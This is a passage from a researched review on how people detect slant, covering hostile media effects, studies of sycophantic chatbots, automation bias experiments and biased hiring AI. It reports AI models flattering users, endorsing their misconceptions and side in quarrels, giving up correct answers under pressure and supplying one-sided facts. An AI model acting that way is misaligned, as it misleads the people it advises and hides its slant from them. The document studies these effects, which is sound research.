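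| Left-leaning | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 | −0.75 | −0.29 |
| Unbiased | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.35 | +0.35 |
| Right-leaning | 0.4 | +0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 | +0.29 | +0.75 |

Each reader trusts the source that shares their lean more than the unbiased source, which is more accurate. Each also thinks the unbiased source favours the other side. This is the absolute hostile media effect, and it arises here even though both readers remember and understand every report correctly.

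Both readers still rank the three sources correctly from left to right, but in this model the ranking can also go wrong. If a source that leans slightly left (−0.2) and is nearly useless (accuracy 0.1) is added, the right-leaning reader gives it a perceived bias of −0.23 and so places the unbiased source, at −0.35, further to the left. This happens because the unbiased source is accurate, and the reader expects accurate sources to sound conservative. In this model, then, a partisan's ranking is most reliable when the sources are about equally accurate.

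Readers would judge the sources better if they knew more. If the correlation between their own conclusions and the truth were 0.5, with the same small lean, the right-leaning reader's trust in the right-leaning source would fall to 0.52, below the 0.6 for the unbiased one. More reading would not change the figures in the table, which already show where beliefs settle after endless observation. Someone who sees how advice turns out can eventually detect an adviser's slant, but these readers never see any results. Gentzkow and colleagues also show that following sources from both sides may leave the disagreement unchanged or make it worse.

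This model is theoretical, and real readers don't compute correlations. It fits the pattern in the United States, where 75% of conservative Republicans said in 2020 that they trusted Fox News and 77% of liberal Democrats said they distrusted it. But the pattern would also fit if people simply preferred news they agree with. The model is more useful for showing that people may distrust a fair source without being careless or hostile, so asking them to think harder may not restore their trust.

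### Stories by machines

If people think machines have no political side, they might see less slant in a story they believe a machine wrote. *Can AI-generated news reduce hostile media perceptions?* tested this in two experiments with 1,197 Americans in September and November 2022. Everyone read the same article, supposedly from USA Today, which gave three arguments for gun regulation and three against. The byline named a human journalist, an AI called JAMIE, or both.

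People who thought an AI had written the article alone saw less bias in its author than people who thought a human had. On a seven-point scale, the difference was 0.53 points in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second. A joint byline made no reliable difference overall, perhaps because people thought the journalist could still choose what to use from the AI's material.

Surprisingly, the AI byline made a difference only among people with negative or middling attitudes to AI. The researchers suggest that these people expected little of a machine and were impressed by a competent article. Alternatively, the attitude scores may have been misread. The researchers describe the scale as running from 1 for agreement to 7 for disagreement with statements such as that AI will benefit humankind, so unless they reversed it, high scores would indicate dislike of AI. They also excluded about a fifth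 of their recruits for failing a check on who had written the article. In 2022 few people had much experience of chatbots, so the results may not hold now.

People can think a machine is unbiased and still not trust it. In the experiment reported in *Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?*, people saw AI journalists as less biased than human ones but trusted the humans more. In *Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?*, 2,011 Americans evaluated news stories from different kinds of sources. They found stories by an AI as untrustworthy as stories from outlets on the opposing political side, and were just as reluctant to read them.

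The gun article was balanced, so people who saw less bias in it judged it more accurately. But the AI byline might also make people less suspicious of a slanted article. For example, readers with a d′ of 0.5 might call 40% of fair articles and 60% of slanted ones slanted. If an AI byline only raised their threshold, so that they called 30% of fair articles slanted, they would catch only 49% of the slanted ones. Neither gun experiment included a slanted article, so they can't show whether the byline made people better judges or just more trusting.

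## Flattering advice: slant towards the listener

Partisans who see hostility in a balanced article are partly reacting to disagreement with their own views. Advice that agrees with the listener lacks that cue, however slanted it is. In experiments, people called a chatbot unbiased when it was instructed to take their side, and highly biased when it was instructed to challenge them. Some users catch chatbots flattering them, often with a test designed to expose it.

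### Sycophancy, politeness and tact

Sycophancy is slant towards what the listener already thinks or wants to hear. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists several things researchers have measured as sycophancy: agreeing with false claims, endorsing what users did in a quarrel, supporting their politics, and failing to question how they describe a situation. Agreement alone isn't sycophancy, since the listener may be right.

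If someone shows a friend a weak short story, the friend can be polite by thanking the writer for sharing it, and tactful by praising the dialogue before saying that the ending doesn't work. Neither changes the friend's verdict. The friend would be sycophantic if they said the story was ready for a publisher because the writer hoped to hear that. Tact can also become slant if the friend softens the criticism so much that the writer doesn't notice it.

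Researchers can test for sycophancy without knowing how good the work is. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had the model GPT-5.4-mini comment on arguments, mathematical work and poems, with and without a remark from the user. Leaving out ties, the feedback was more positive than without the remark in 95% of comparisons when the user claimed to like the work, and in 2% when the user claimed to dislike it. The user's opinion doesn't change the quality of the work, so this difference is slant.

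Advice can flatter listeners while disagreeing with them. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and a model replies "You did what's right for you", the model contradicts the user but still tells them what they hoped to hear. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, call this social sycophancy. It is hard to check for because no fact can establish whether the user behaved well.

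### Why agreement hides slant

If a chatbot gives each user an answer close to their own opinion, users who consider their own opinion neutral will think the answer is fair. Two neighbours with opposite politics could each get a slanted answer and both be satisfied. If they had read the same newspaper article, they might have argued about it and learned something, but they are unlikely to compare private conversations.

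Even a listener who reasons carefully can be misled by flattering advice. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows mathematically how a perfectly rational listener would respond to an adviser who picks examples that fit the listener's theory. Suppose a hidden rule allows every even number from 1 to 100, but the listener thinks it equally likely that the rule allows only multiples of four. The listener asks for an example and the adviser gives 12, which does fit the rule. There are 25 multiples of four and 50 even numbers, so a random example would be 12 with probability 1 in 25 under the listener's theory and 1 in 50 under the real rule. A listener who assumes the adviser chose at random should therefore double the odds of the wrong theory.

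After five such examples the odds are 32 to 1, and the listener is 97% sure of something false without having heard a false statement. Random examples would probably have exposed the mistake, because the chance that five random even numbers are all multiples of four is 1 in 32.

In an experiment from the same work, people tried to discover a rule about number sequences. Of those who used an ordinary GPT chatbot, 5.9% found it, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random sequences that fitted the rule. Results with the ordinary chatbot were indistinguishable from results with one instructed to supply confirming evidence. To detect this kind of slant, people would have to ask how the adviser chose the examples. Enke's participants averaged only the numbers they could see, which suggests that many people would not think to ask.

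### Advice about quarrels

Cheng and colleagues tested how often 11 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, endorsed what users had done or planned to do. The models did so 49% more often than humans, or 50% in the team's 2025 preprint. These gaps are probably in percentage points. On general requests for advice, Reddit users and professional columnists endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models' lead was 48%, which would put them at about 87% if the lead is in percentage points.

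The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts where the community had blamed the poster. The models sided with the poster in 51% of them, about what random guessing would produce, since they had to choose between two verdicts.

Naveed and Fain ran a stricter test, using 1,591 pairs of posts, with each pair describing the same quarrel from opposite sides. GPT-5.4-mini told both parties they weren't at fault in 25% of pairs. When instructed to put accuracy before agreement, it still did so in 19%. Some of these verdicts may be fair, since a quarrel can happen without anyone being at fault.

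Cheng and colleagues tested how such advice affects people in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. The preprint reported two of them, with 1,604 people. Participants got either a sycophantic answer that took their side or one that blamed them. In two experiments they imagined being in a quarrel from the Reddit forum, and in the third they discussed a real quarrel of their own over eight rounds of chat. The table shows how much higher or lower the sycophantic group's average was than the other group's on a seven-point scale.

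| | Imagined quarrel | Imagined quarrel, answer labelled as human or AI | Own quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Sense of being in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

People also rated the sycophantic answers 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the two experiments from the preprint, they trusted the sycophantic adviser 6 to 9% more and were 13% more willing to use it again. People trusted an answer less when it was labelled as written by an AI, but it swayed them just as much. Musso and Kappes's investors similarly preferred human advisers but followed the AI's advice about as much.

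Participants called the chatbot objective about as often when it took their side as when it didn't. For the preprint, Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4o search participants' written comments for remarks that the AI was objective or unbiased. It found them in 7% of comments from the sycophantic group and 8% from the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant. The article in *Science* puts this more strongly, saying that participants "frequently" called sycophantic models objective, fair or honest. By the preprint's count, such remarks were not very frequent, though many people may have thought the chatbot fair without writing so. Mistaking a sycophantic adviser for an objective one seems to matter, because in the experiment with labels, sycophantic answers had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective.

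However, the critic's advice was slanted too. In the live chats, the researchers told one chatbot to treat whatever the user had done as justified, and the other to treat it as unjustified and morally unacceptable. Without a fair chatbot, we can't calculate a false-alarm rate or d′. The effects in the table are also differences between praise and blame, so some of them may come from the blame. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral answers, but found that people often read them as approval.

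The sycophantic chatbot's advice was slanted partly by what it left out. Fewer than 10% of its replies suggested considering how the other person saw things. Someone who is angry with a flatmate is unlikely to notice that a reply leaves out the flatmate's point of view.

### Seeing bias only in the challenger

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, asked directly about bias in three experiments with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first, in which 1,083 Americans talked to a version of GPT-4o. The chatbot was instructed to validate one group's views on gun control and to question another's. A third group discussed gun control with GPT-4o with neither instruction, and a fourth talked about cats and dogs. The later experiments added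 other models and the topics of abortion, immigration and healthcare.

People saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased, although both kinds were instructed to respond to the user's opinion in a fixed way, whatever the evidence. People therefore noticed slant only when it went against them, as we would expect if they were mostly detecting disagreement.

The conversations changed opinions slightly. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the validating chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and made them 4.04 points more certain. The challenging chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme, and GPT-4o without instructions did not make them significantly more extreme.

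In the last experiment, Rathje and colleagues tested facts and validation separately. Some chatbots backed up their agreement or disagreement with facts, and others only validated people's views or disagreed with them. One-sided facts made people's views more extreme, while validation made the conversation enjoyable. So validation, which people would most easily recognise as flattery, wasn't what changed their minds. A chatbot that stopped complimenting its users could still give them one-sided facts, and they would have even less reason to suspect it.

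Comments from participants in *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) also suggest that a chatbot can arouse suspicion if it agrees with people often enough. Some participants complained that constant agreement made the chatbot less credible. But one man, whose chatbot had moved towards his opinion in a neutral tone, thought it was fine for an AI to adjust if the user had good arguments.

### Accuracy and approval

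Naveed and Fain compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their instructions. They first had each version answer factual questions while a simulated user kept arguing for a different answer. They then tested the same versions with people. In one study, 200 people discussed three policies, such as a four-day working week, with the chatbot. In another, 198 people wrote two emails and revised them using the chatbot's feedback.

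| Instructions | Correct after pressure | Answers that validated the user | Discussions after which people changed their opinion | Average gain in writing score (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy first | 81.9% | 50% | 36.1% | 0.34 |
| None (the default) | 59.6% | 78% | 37.7% | 0.29 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 94% | 35.7% | 0.32 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 94% | 38.9% | 0.24 |

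All four got 53 to 54% right on a general knowledge test without any pressure. The instructions changed how easily the model gave in to pressure, but hardly changed its accuracy without it.

On a five-point scale, people who discussed policies with the accuracy-first version rated it 0.78 points less respectful, 0.64 less satisfying and 0.52 less trustworthy than the default. But the two sycophantic versions got no higher ratings than the default, so people's ratings did not distinguish the default from a version that usually abandoned the truth under pressure. There may have been little room for higher ratings, since the default already validated users in 78% of its answers and averaged 4.41 out of 5 for satisfaction.

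These results don't show that people prefer wrong answers. Participants never saw the test under pressure, and questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics have no agreed right answer. The accuracy-first version may also have disagreed unpleasantly, despite instructions to be respectful. Naveed and Fain point out that they can't separate the effect of disagreement from that of tone.

The researchers found no significant difference between the versions in how often people changed their opinions or in the quality of the finished emails. People lost confidence in their opinion after 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version, compared with 3.6% with the default, but the overall difference between versions narrowly missed significance after correction for the number of tests. With about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed modest effects on opinions. The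 writing result is firmer, because the data rule out differences from the default of more than about 0.2 points out of 5. However, the emails were short, and most people can write something like a complaint about headphones without much help.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Schwardmann, 2026) reports more reassuring results from a larger experiment, in which 1,500 people made decisions in 30 settings. The AI used flattering language and offered more considerations in favour of what users were already inclined to do. Yet on average its advice moved people away from their initial leanings, which the vast majority of the experts surveyed had not predicted. Making the AI more sycophantic weakened this effect. Advice slanted towards listeners can evidently still give them enough new information to change their minds, and people who would otherwise have consulted nobody may be better off with it.

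Schwardmann also found that participants did not prefer greater sycophancy, which seems to conflict with Cheng and Rathje. But their experiments compared a flatterer with an adviser who opposed the user. People may dislike contradiction more than they like extra flattery. That would also explain why Naveed and Fain's accuracy-first version lost approval while the sycophantic versions gained none.

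### Users who set traps

In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), 24 beginners in machine learning each used two chatbots to repair two faulty programs. One chatbot endorsed the beginner's misconceptions and the other corrected them, and the researchers designed them to behave alike otherwise. Using both gave the beginners an unusually good opportunity to notice sycophancy. They did worse with the endorsing chatbot, but 71% said they had noticed no difference, and on average they rated the two equally helpful and reliable. Most people use one chatbot at a time, so they have even less opportunity to notice sycophancy. An expert would have recognised the misconceptions, though, and 24 people is a small sample.

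Many people notice when a chatbot flatters them. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) used 73 keywords related to sycophancy to find 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, from July to December 2025. Some users simply noticed the praise, such as one who was tired of hearing that every question was "beautiful". Others ran tests. One proposed bad business ideas to see whether ChatGPT would object, and it endorsed them all. Users also pretended to be someone else, put the same question to other models, or reworded it to see whether the answer changed.

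Praise is the easiest sign to spot, but it is a poor guide to whether the advice itself is slanted. Naveed and Fain's two sycophantic versions validated users equally often, yet one gave the right answer after pressure five times as often as the other. Proposing a bad idea tests for slant only if the user knows that the idea is bad. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that other models may share the slant, so asking a second model may not reveal it.

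Posing as the other party in a quarrel is a better test, because it shows whether the verdict depends on who is asking. The test needs several quarrels, since even the accuracy-first version sometimes cleared both sides. Rewording the question can mislead if it also changes the facts. One Reddit user found that ChatGPT gave a more balanced answer to a general question about bananas than to one that mentioned feeling unwell after eating them. A good doctor would also answer those questions differently, so a fairer test keeps the symptoms the same and changes only what the user claims to believe about the cause.

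The people in this study selected themselves by posting, and the researchers then selected posts by keyword. Such a sample can show that some users notice sycophancy and how they detect it, including methods that no experimenter had thought to look for. It can't show what share of users notice, because people who were flattered without realising it had nothing to post. It also can't show how often the complaints were right. A user who complains that ChatGPT always gives in may have been right in each disagreement, and Noshin and colleagues had no independent check on the conversations.

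Some users who noticed the flattery welcomed it and had no wish to correct or report it. From a rough count of emotional words, the researchers estimated that about 10% of the discussion was positive about sycophancy or similar behaviour and 9% was negative. Users who were lonely or recovering from trauma described the validation as a comfort, and some credited it with saving their lives.

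## Automation bias: when people stop checking

Some Reddit users went to the trouble of setting traps for a chatbot, but people often skip much easier checks when a machine gives them a recommendation. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation instead of checking other available information. In a flight simulator, students followed about two thirds of a computer's wrong instructions, although the correct readings were on the same screen. In a simulated hiring task, people mostly chose candidates from whichever racial group a biased AI recommended. People who don't look at the evidence can't see that the advice departs from it, so slanted advice can influence them even if nobody argues for it.

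### Errors of omission and commission

People make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the machine didn't report it. They make an error of commission when they follow a machine's wrong instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it. For example, a pharmacist makes an error of omission by dispensing a dangerous pair of drugs that the software failed to flag, when both were visible on the prescription. Dispensing ten times the normal dose because the software recommended it, when the right dose is printed on the packet, is an error of commission.

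*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) limits the term to cases where the person could have known better. A pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction shows automation bias if the flight instruments contradict the instruction, but not if the pilot had no evidence against it. Jovchevski and colleagues call the bias weak when people don't consult the contrary evidence, and strong when they see it and follow the machine anyway. In the 2003 Iraq War, operators of the American Patriot missile system had noticed that some of its displays were wrong, but they still acted on its classification of threats. The missiles hit a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen.

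Complacency means watching a machine less closely as trust in it grows. It is close to the weak form of automation bias, and Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, use the two terms interchangeably. Relying on a machine is often justified, though. A shopkeeper who never checks the till's addition is sensible, because tills rarely add wrongly and checking every sale would take too long. General trust in machines also differs from automation bias, because it is an attitude, and people can follow a machine too readily without thinking very highly of it.

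### The flight simulator

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment in 1999, and Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, gives the details. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also had to watch gauges and a map, and press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the plane passed a marker. Half had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The researchers warned this half that the aid could make mistakes but said the gauges and map were always right. There were 100 events over eight flights. The aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

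Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%). Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

Researchers disagree about whether people stop checking to save effort or because they overrate the machine. The experiment gives some support to the first explanation, since the students thought the aid was right about 82% of the time when it was right 94% of the time. Students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of commission (r = 0.66). Those who thought it gave more wrong instructions followed fewer of them (r = −0.44), so their opinion of the machine mattered too.

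Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events on average, compared with 83.7 for those without it. The aid raised accuracy by about 13 percentage points on the 88 ordinary events and lowered it by about 52 points on the 12 where it failed. At those rates, it would reduce overall accuracy only if it failed on more than a fifth of events. People have little reason to keep checking a machine this good, even though checking would have raised the students' scores further.

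In a second experiment with 144 students, Skitka tried several remedies. Adding a second crew member made no significant difference, and neither did telling students that they must verify instructions or showing the word "Verify" beside each one. Students who learned about the two kinds of error beforehand followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after the usual training, but they missed just as many events that the machine didn't announce. A wrong instruction gives people something to check, but nothing prompts them to check when a machine fails to report an event or when slanted advice leaves out a fact.

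Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit display showed a false engine fire message. The researchers had reminded the pilots that a real fire would also show on five other indicators. Almost all of them shut down the engine, yet they said in a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone wasn't enough reason to. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots in a simulator were also likely to "remember" expected signs that hadn't been there. People's own accounts may therefore overstate how carefully they checked.

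### Expertise, workload and accountability

Experts follow wrong advice less than beginners do, but still often. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

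| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 1998 study in which more experienced pilots were more likely to make errors of omission. Perhaps expertise helps people recognise a wrong suggestion but doesn't help them notice a missing one.

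Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review lists workload, time pressure and accountability among the influences on automation bias. It also found more bias when a machine recommends a specific action than when it only helps with the analysis. According to Romeo and Conti, earlier reviews identified the difficulty of checking as a major cause, and found the bias even in people who had only one task. The reviews also report that when a machine improves, people trust it more and scrutinise it less.

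The difficulty of checking matters especially for slant. A student in the simulator could check an instruction by glancing at a gauge, but a voter might have to read for an evening to check whether a chatbot has summarised a tax debate fairly. Adding explanations to the advice may not solve this problem. Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants and concluded that explanations can make a system more acceptable but often don't improve decisions. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Image-based explanations did not significantly reduce this effect.

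The evidence on accountability is mixed. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in 2000 that people made fewer errors of commission when the researchers held them accountable for accuracy, as Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) note in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. But when Mosier and colleagues imposed accountability on professional pilots, it had no significant effect. Pilots who personally felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, though they may have been more conscientious to begin with. Pilots are also already responsible for lives at work, so an experimenter may not be able to make them feel much more accountable.

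### Random errors and one-sided errors

The simulator's aid made mistakes, but they didn't favour anyone. If a machine makes just as many mistakes but they all favour one side, its advice is slanted overall, and the people using it may not notice the difference.

Suppose recruiters use an AI to screen 1,000 applicants from the north of a country and 1,000 from the south. Half of each group are suitable, and the AI gives a wrong recommendation on 200 of the 2,000. If its errors are random, it rejects 50 suitable people and approves 50 unsuitable ones in each group. If they are one-sided, it approves 100 unsuitable northerners and rejects 100 suitable southerners. Recruiters who follow 65% of the wrong recommendations, as the students did, and otherwise judge correctly would produce these results:

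| | Random errors | One-sided errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 130 | 130 |
| Suitable people rejected | 65 | 65 |
| Northerners approved | 500 | 565 |
| Southerners approved | 500 | 435 |

Random errors are just as bad for individuals as one-sided errors, but they cancel out in the totals, while one-sided errors leave a gap of 130 between two equally suitable groups. A recruiter who handles 20 applications will see about two wrong recommendations either way, which is far too few to reveal a pattern. If the recruiters took advice from many different people, some of those advisers' leanings might also cancel out, but that can't happen if everyone uses the same model.

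### A hiring AI that favours one group

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested one-sided recommendations on 528 Americans. For each job, participants read five CVs and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were equally qualified. Two of them were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified, so anyone who avoided that person had to choose two people from one racial group and one from the other.

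Participants did this once without advice, and then with balanced, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations in random order. The researchers based the moderate bias on the preferences of three real language models. The severely biased AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. 1,526 decisions remained after exclusions, which were partly due to an error in some recommendations. The table shows the estimated probability that a participant chose more white than non-white candidates.

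| AI's recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 9% | 14% |

Participants showed no significant racial preference when they received no AI recommendations or balanced ones. When the recommendations were severely biased, participants favoured the same group as the AI about 90% of the time for high-status jobs and 85% for low-status ones. When the bias was moderate, their choices did not differ significantly from the AI's.

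This differs somewhat from the automation bias in the simulator, where a gauge contradicted the machine. The four candidates were equally good, so recruiters had no strong reason to reject a recommendation, and following it may have been a reasonable way to break a tie. The only warning was the race of the recommended candidates, and one screen doesn't show much of a pattern, since an AI that recommended two of the four at random would pick two from the same group a third of the time. The experiment shows that people pass on slant when their own judgment doesn't favour anyone, but it can't show how often they would follow a recommendation to choose a clearly worse candidate.

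A poor opinion of the AI gave people limited protection from its bias. Among participants who rated its recommendations as low in quality, severe bias against white candidates still lowered the probability of favouring them for high-status jobs by 45 percentage points. Among those who called the recommendations unimportant, severe bias shifted choices by only 4 points on average when it matched common stereotypes, such as by favouring white candidates for high-status jobs, but by 49 points when it went against them. These participants may have been on guard only against the kind of bias they had heard of, or they may have welcomed a reason to go against a stereotype. This analysis was exploratory, so it needs repeating.

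The University of Washington, where Wilson works, suggests that people followed severe bias only 90% of the time because some recognised it, but that recognising it wasn't enough to cancel its effect. That is possible, but the researchers asked participants about the quality and importance of the recommendations, not whether they had noticed any bias, so there is no hit rate to compare with those for sponsored books. Wilson and colleagues do cite a 2024 study by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, on German and Turkish candidates, in which people relied less on the AI when they noticed its bias.

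The University also says that bias dropped by 13% when participants first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly they link racial groups with high or low status. The test changed the overall pattern of choices across jobs, but no individual comparison was statistically significant. The participants were ordinary people recruited online. Experienced recruiters might do better, although the radiologists' results are not encouraging.

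### Keeping the bias after the machine has gone

A biased AI may keep influencing people after they stop using it. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) reports three experiments in which people classified cases in a simulated medical diagnosis, some with help from a biased AI. When the people who had used the AI later worked without it, they made the same errors it had made.

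They could easily have avoided those errors. A later study, *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, explains that the task had clear criteria, that people could do it well without help, and that the AI's mistakes were noticeable. It also describes clinicians who, apparently without meaning to, changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI's predictions.

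Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, found that people who repeatedly interacted with biased AI systems became more biased themselves. This happened across several kinds of judgment and with a widely used text-to-image system.

One explanation is that people treat the AI's answers as worked examples and learn a rule from them, which is possible when the errors are one-sided but not when they are random. A person who has learned the rule will think the AI's slanted answers are correct, much as a partisan thinks an article from their own side is fair. This also makes slant harder to measure. If a hospital tested its AI against the unaided judgment of doctors who had used it for a year, it might find close agreement because the doctors had learned the AI's errors.

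### Do people expect machines to be neutral?

People may check machines less because they don't expect them to be biased. Bonezzi and Ostinelli (2021) found that people perceived less discrimination when an algorithm made a decision than when a person did. In four studies reported in *For Me or Against Me?*, people who received an unfavourable decision thought it fairer, and were more willing to accept it, if it came from an AI. A rejected loan applicant might suspect that a bank manager disliked them, but is less likely to suspect this of a program, even though the program could have learned a preference from past decisions.

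Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge (2024) found that people see their own biases more readily in an algorithm's decisions than in their own. This is compatible with the apparently opposite finding above, which compares the algorithm with another person rather than with oneself. People with a bias blind spot could easily think an algorithm is fairer than a bank manager but less fair than they are. Showing people an algorithm's version of their own decisions might therefore help them recognise a bias they would otherwise deny.

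People's behaviour can differ from their beliefs about fairness. Amiot, Charoy and Dinet (2023), in *Whom Do We Trust?*, had 48 people answer 20 questions about surviving in the wilderness, with help from an assistant. An experimenter played the assistant from the same script every time, but half of the participants thought it was a chatbot. On half of the questions, the assistant challenged whatever answer the participant gave. People followed the supposed chatbot's advice 64% of the time and the human's 31%.

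The people who thought they were talking to a human wrote 75 messages justifying their answers, compared with four in the chatbot group. Having to defend an answer may make people think about it, which would partly explain why this group changed its answers less often. The supposed chatbot also replied faster and made no typos, so it may have seemed more competent. The study is small, and in Musso and Kappes's larger investment experiments people followed human and AI advice about equally, so it's uncertain how much people's belief that machines are neutral changes what they do.

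### Friendly and confident mistakes

Machines can also gain trust by seeming less like machines. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar told 477 people that they were testing a new AI health assistant, which then gave them false information in a more conversational or less conversational style. One claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer (McVerry 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). People trusted the assistant more when it was more conversational. Liao and Sundar think this is because people thought less about the idea that machines are mechanical and incapable of subjective judgment. That idea makes a machine seem like a fair judge but a poor adviser, so a chatbot may lose little trust by sounding human.

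Some participants could also check the information through a small warning icon, a button they could choose to click, or a button they had to click before continuing. The icon alone didn't reduce trust, and only people who clicked a button trusted the assistant less. Nearly half of those given the optional button clicked it, but they may already have been more sceptical, so its effect is hard to judge. A fact-checking button would also miss an answer that misleads by omission.

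Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports on an experiment testing "cognitive surrender", the tendency to let an AI's answer override one's own thinking. The 359 participants followed the AI's correct answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. If we treat not following an answer as calling it wrong, the hit rate is 20.2% and the false-alarm rate is 7.3%, which gives a d′ of 0.62. People had some ability to spot wrong answers, but they rejected an answer only when it seemed very wrong.

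Marcoccia and colleagues examined whether an AI makes people less willing to admit that they don't know. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six hard questions about details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. Some could consult an AI, and the researchers chose a model that almost always got these questions wrong.

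In one experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while people with it declined 3%. When the AI's answer appeared without anyone asking for it, people declined 35% without the AI and 1% with it. Across the experiments, when no money was at stake, the share of correct answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2% with the AI. Some people must have dropped a right answer for a wrong one, since only replacing "I don't know" with mistakes would have left the number of correct answers unchanged. Confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale in the one experiment that measured it.

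Paying people for accuracy helped a little. In three of the experiments, some participants earned ten cents for a right answer, lost ten for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering was worthwhile only if they were more than 50% sure. In the version that reminded them of this before every question, people with the AI asked for its advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, down from 5.3 without payment. But they still got 76% of the questions wrong, got 16% right and declined 8%, losing about 36 cents on average. People without the AI lost about 3 cents.

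These participants deferred much more than those in judge-adviser experiments, perhaps because judges have to make their own estimate first. Marcoccia's participants could consult the AI before committing to an answer, as most people do when they ask a chatbot a question, so many may never have had their own answer to compare with the AI's.

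## Slanted chatbots and writing assistants: being moved without noticing

People who consult an AI before forming an opinion can't easily tell afterwards whether it influenced them, because they have no earlier opinion to compare with the new one. In several experiments, slanted chatbots and autocomplete tools changed people's opinions on political and social questions. Most people who used the slanted autocomplete called its suggestions balanced. People were better at recognizing slant in a strongly partisan chatbot, which about 54% of its users called biased, compared with about 15% of users of a neutral one. It's still unclear whether noticing the slant protected them.

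### Noticing slant and noticing its effect

Someone may know that their newspaper leans conservative and still not notice that its daily front-page crime stories have led them to think crime is the country's main problem. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, makes a similar point about scientists who ask an AI to comment on their grant proposals. A scientist can spot a wrong suggestion, but may not notice that the AI has changed which problems seem worth thinking about. The AI can have this effect even if the scientist rejects every suggestion.

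To notice an effect on themselves, people have to know what they would have thought otherwise. An experimenter can estimate this from a control group, but an individual can rely only on memory. In one task from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI's answer and could change their own. They switched in 33% of the cases where the AI disagreed. Their own judgments also became more biased, and a gradual change like that is much harder to notice than switching an answer.

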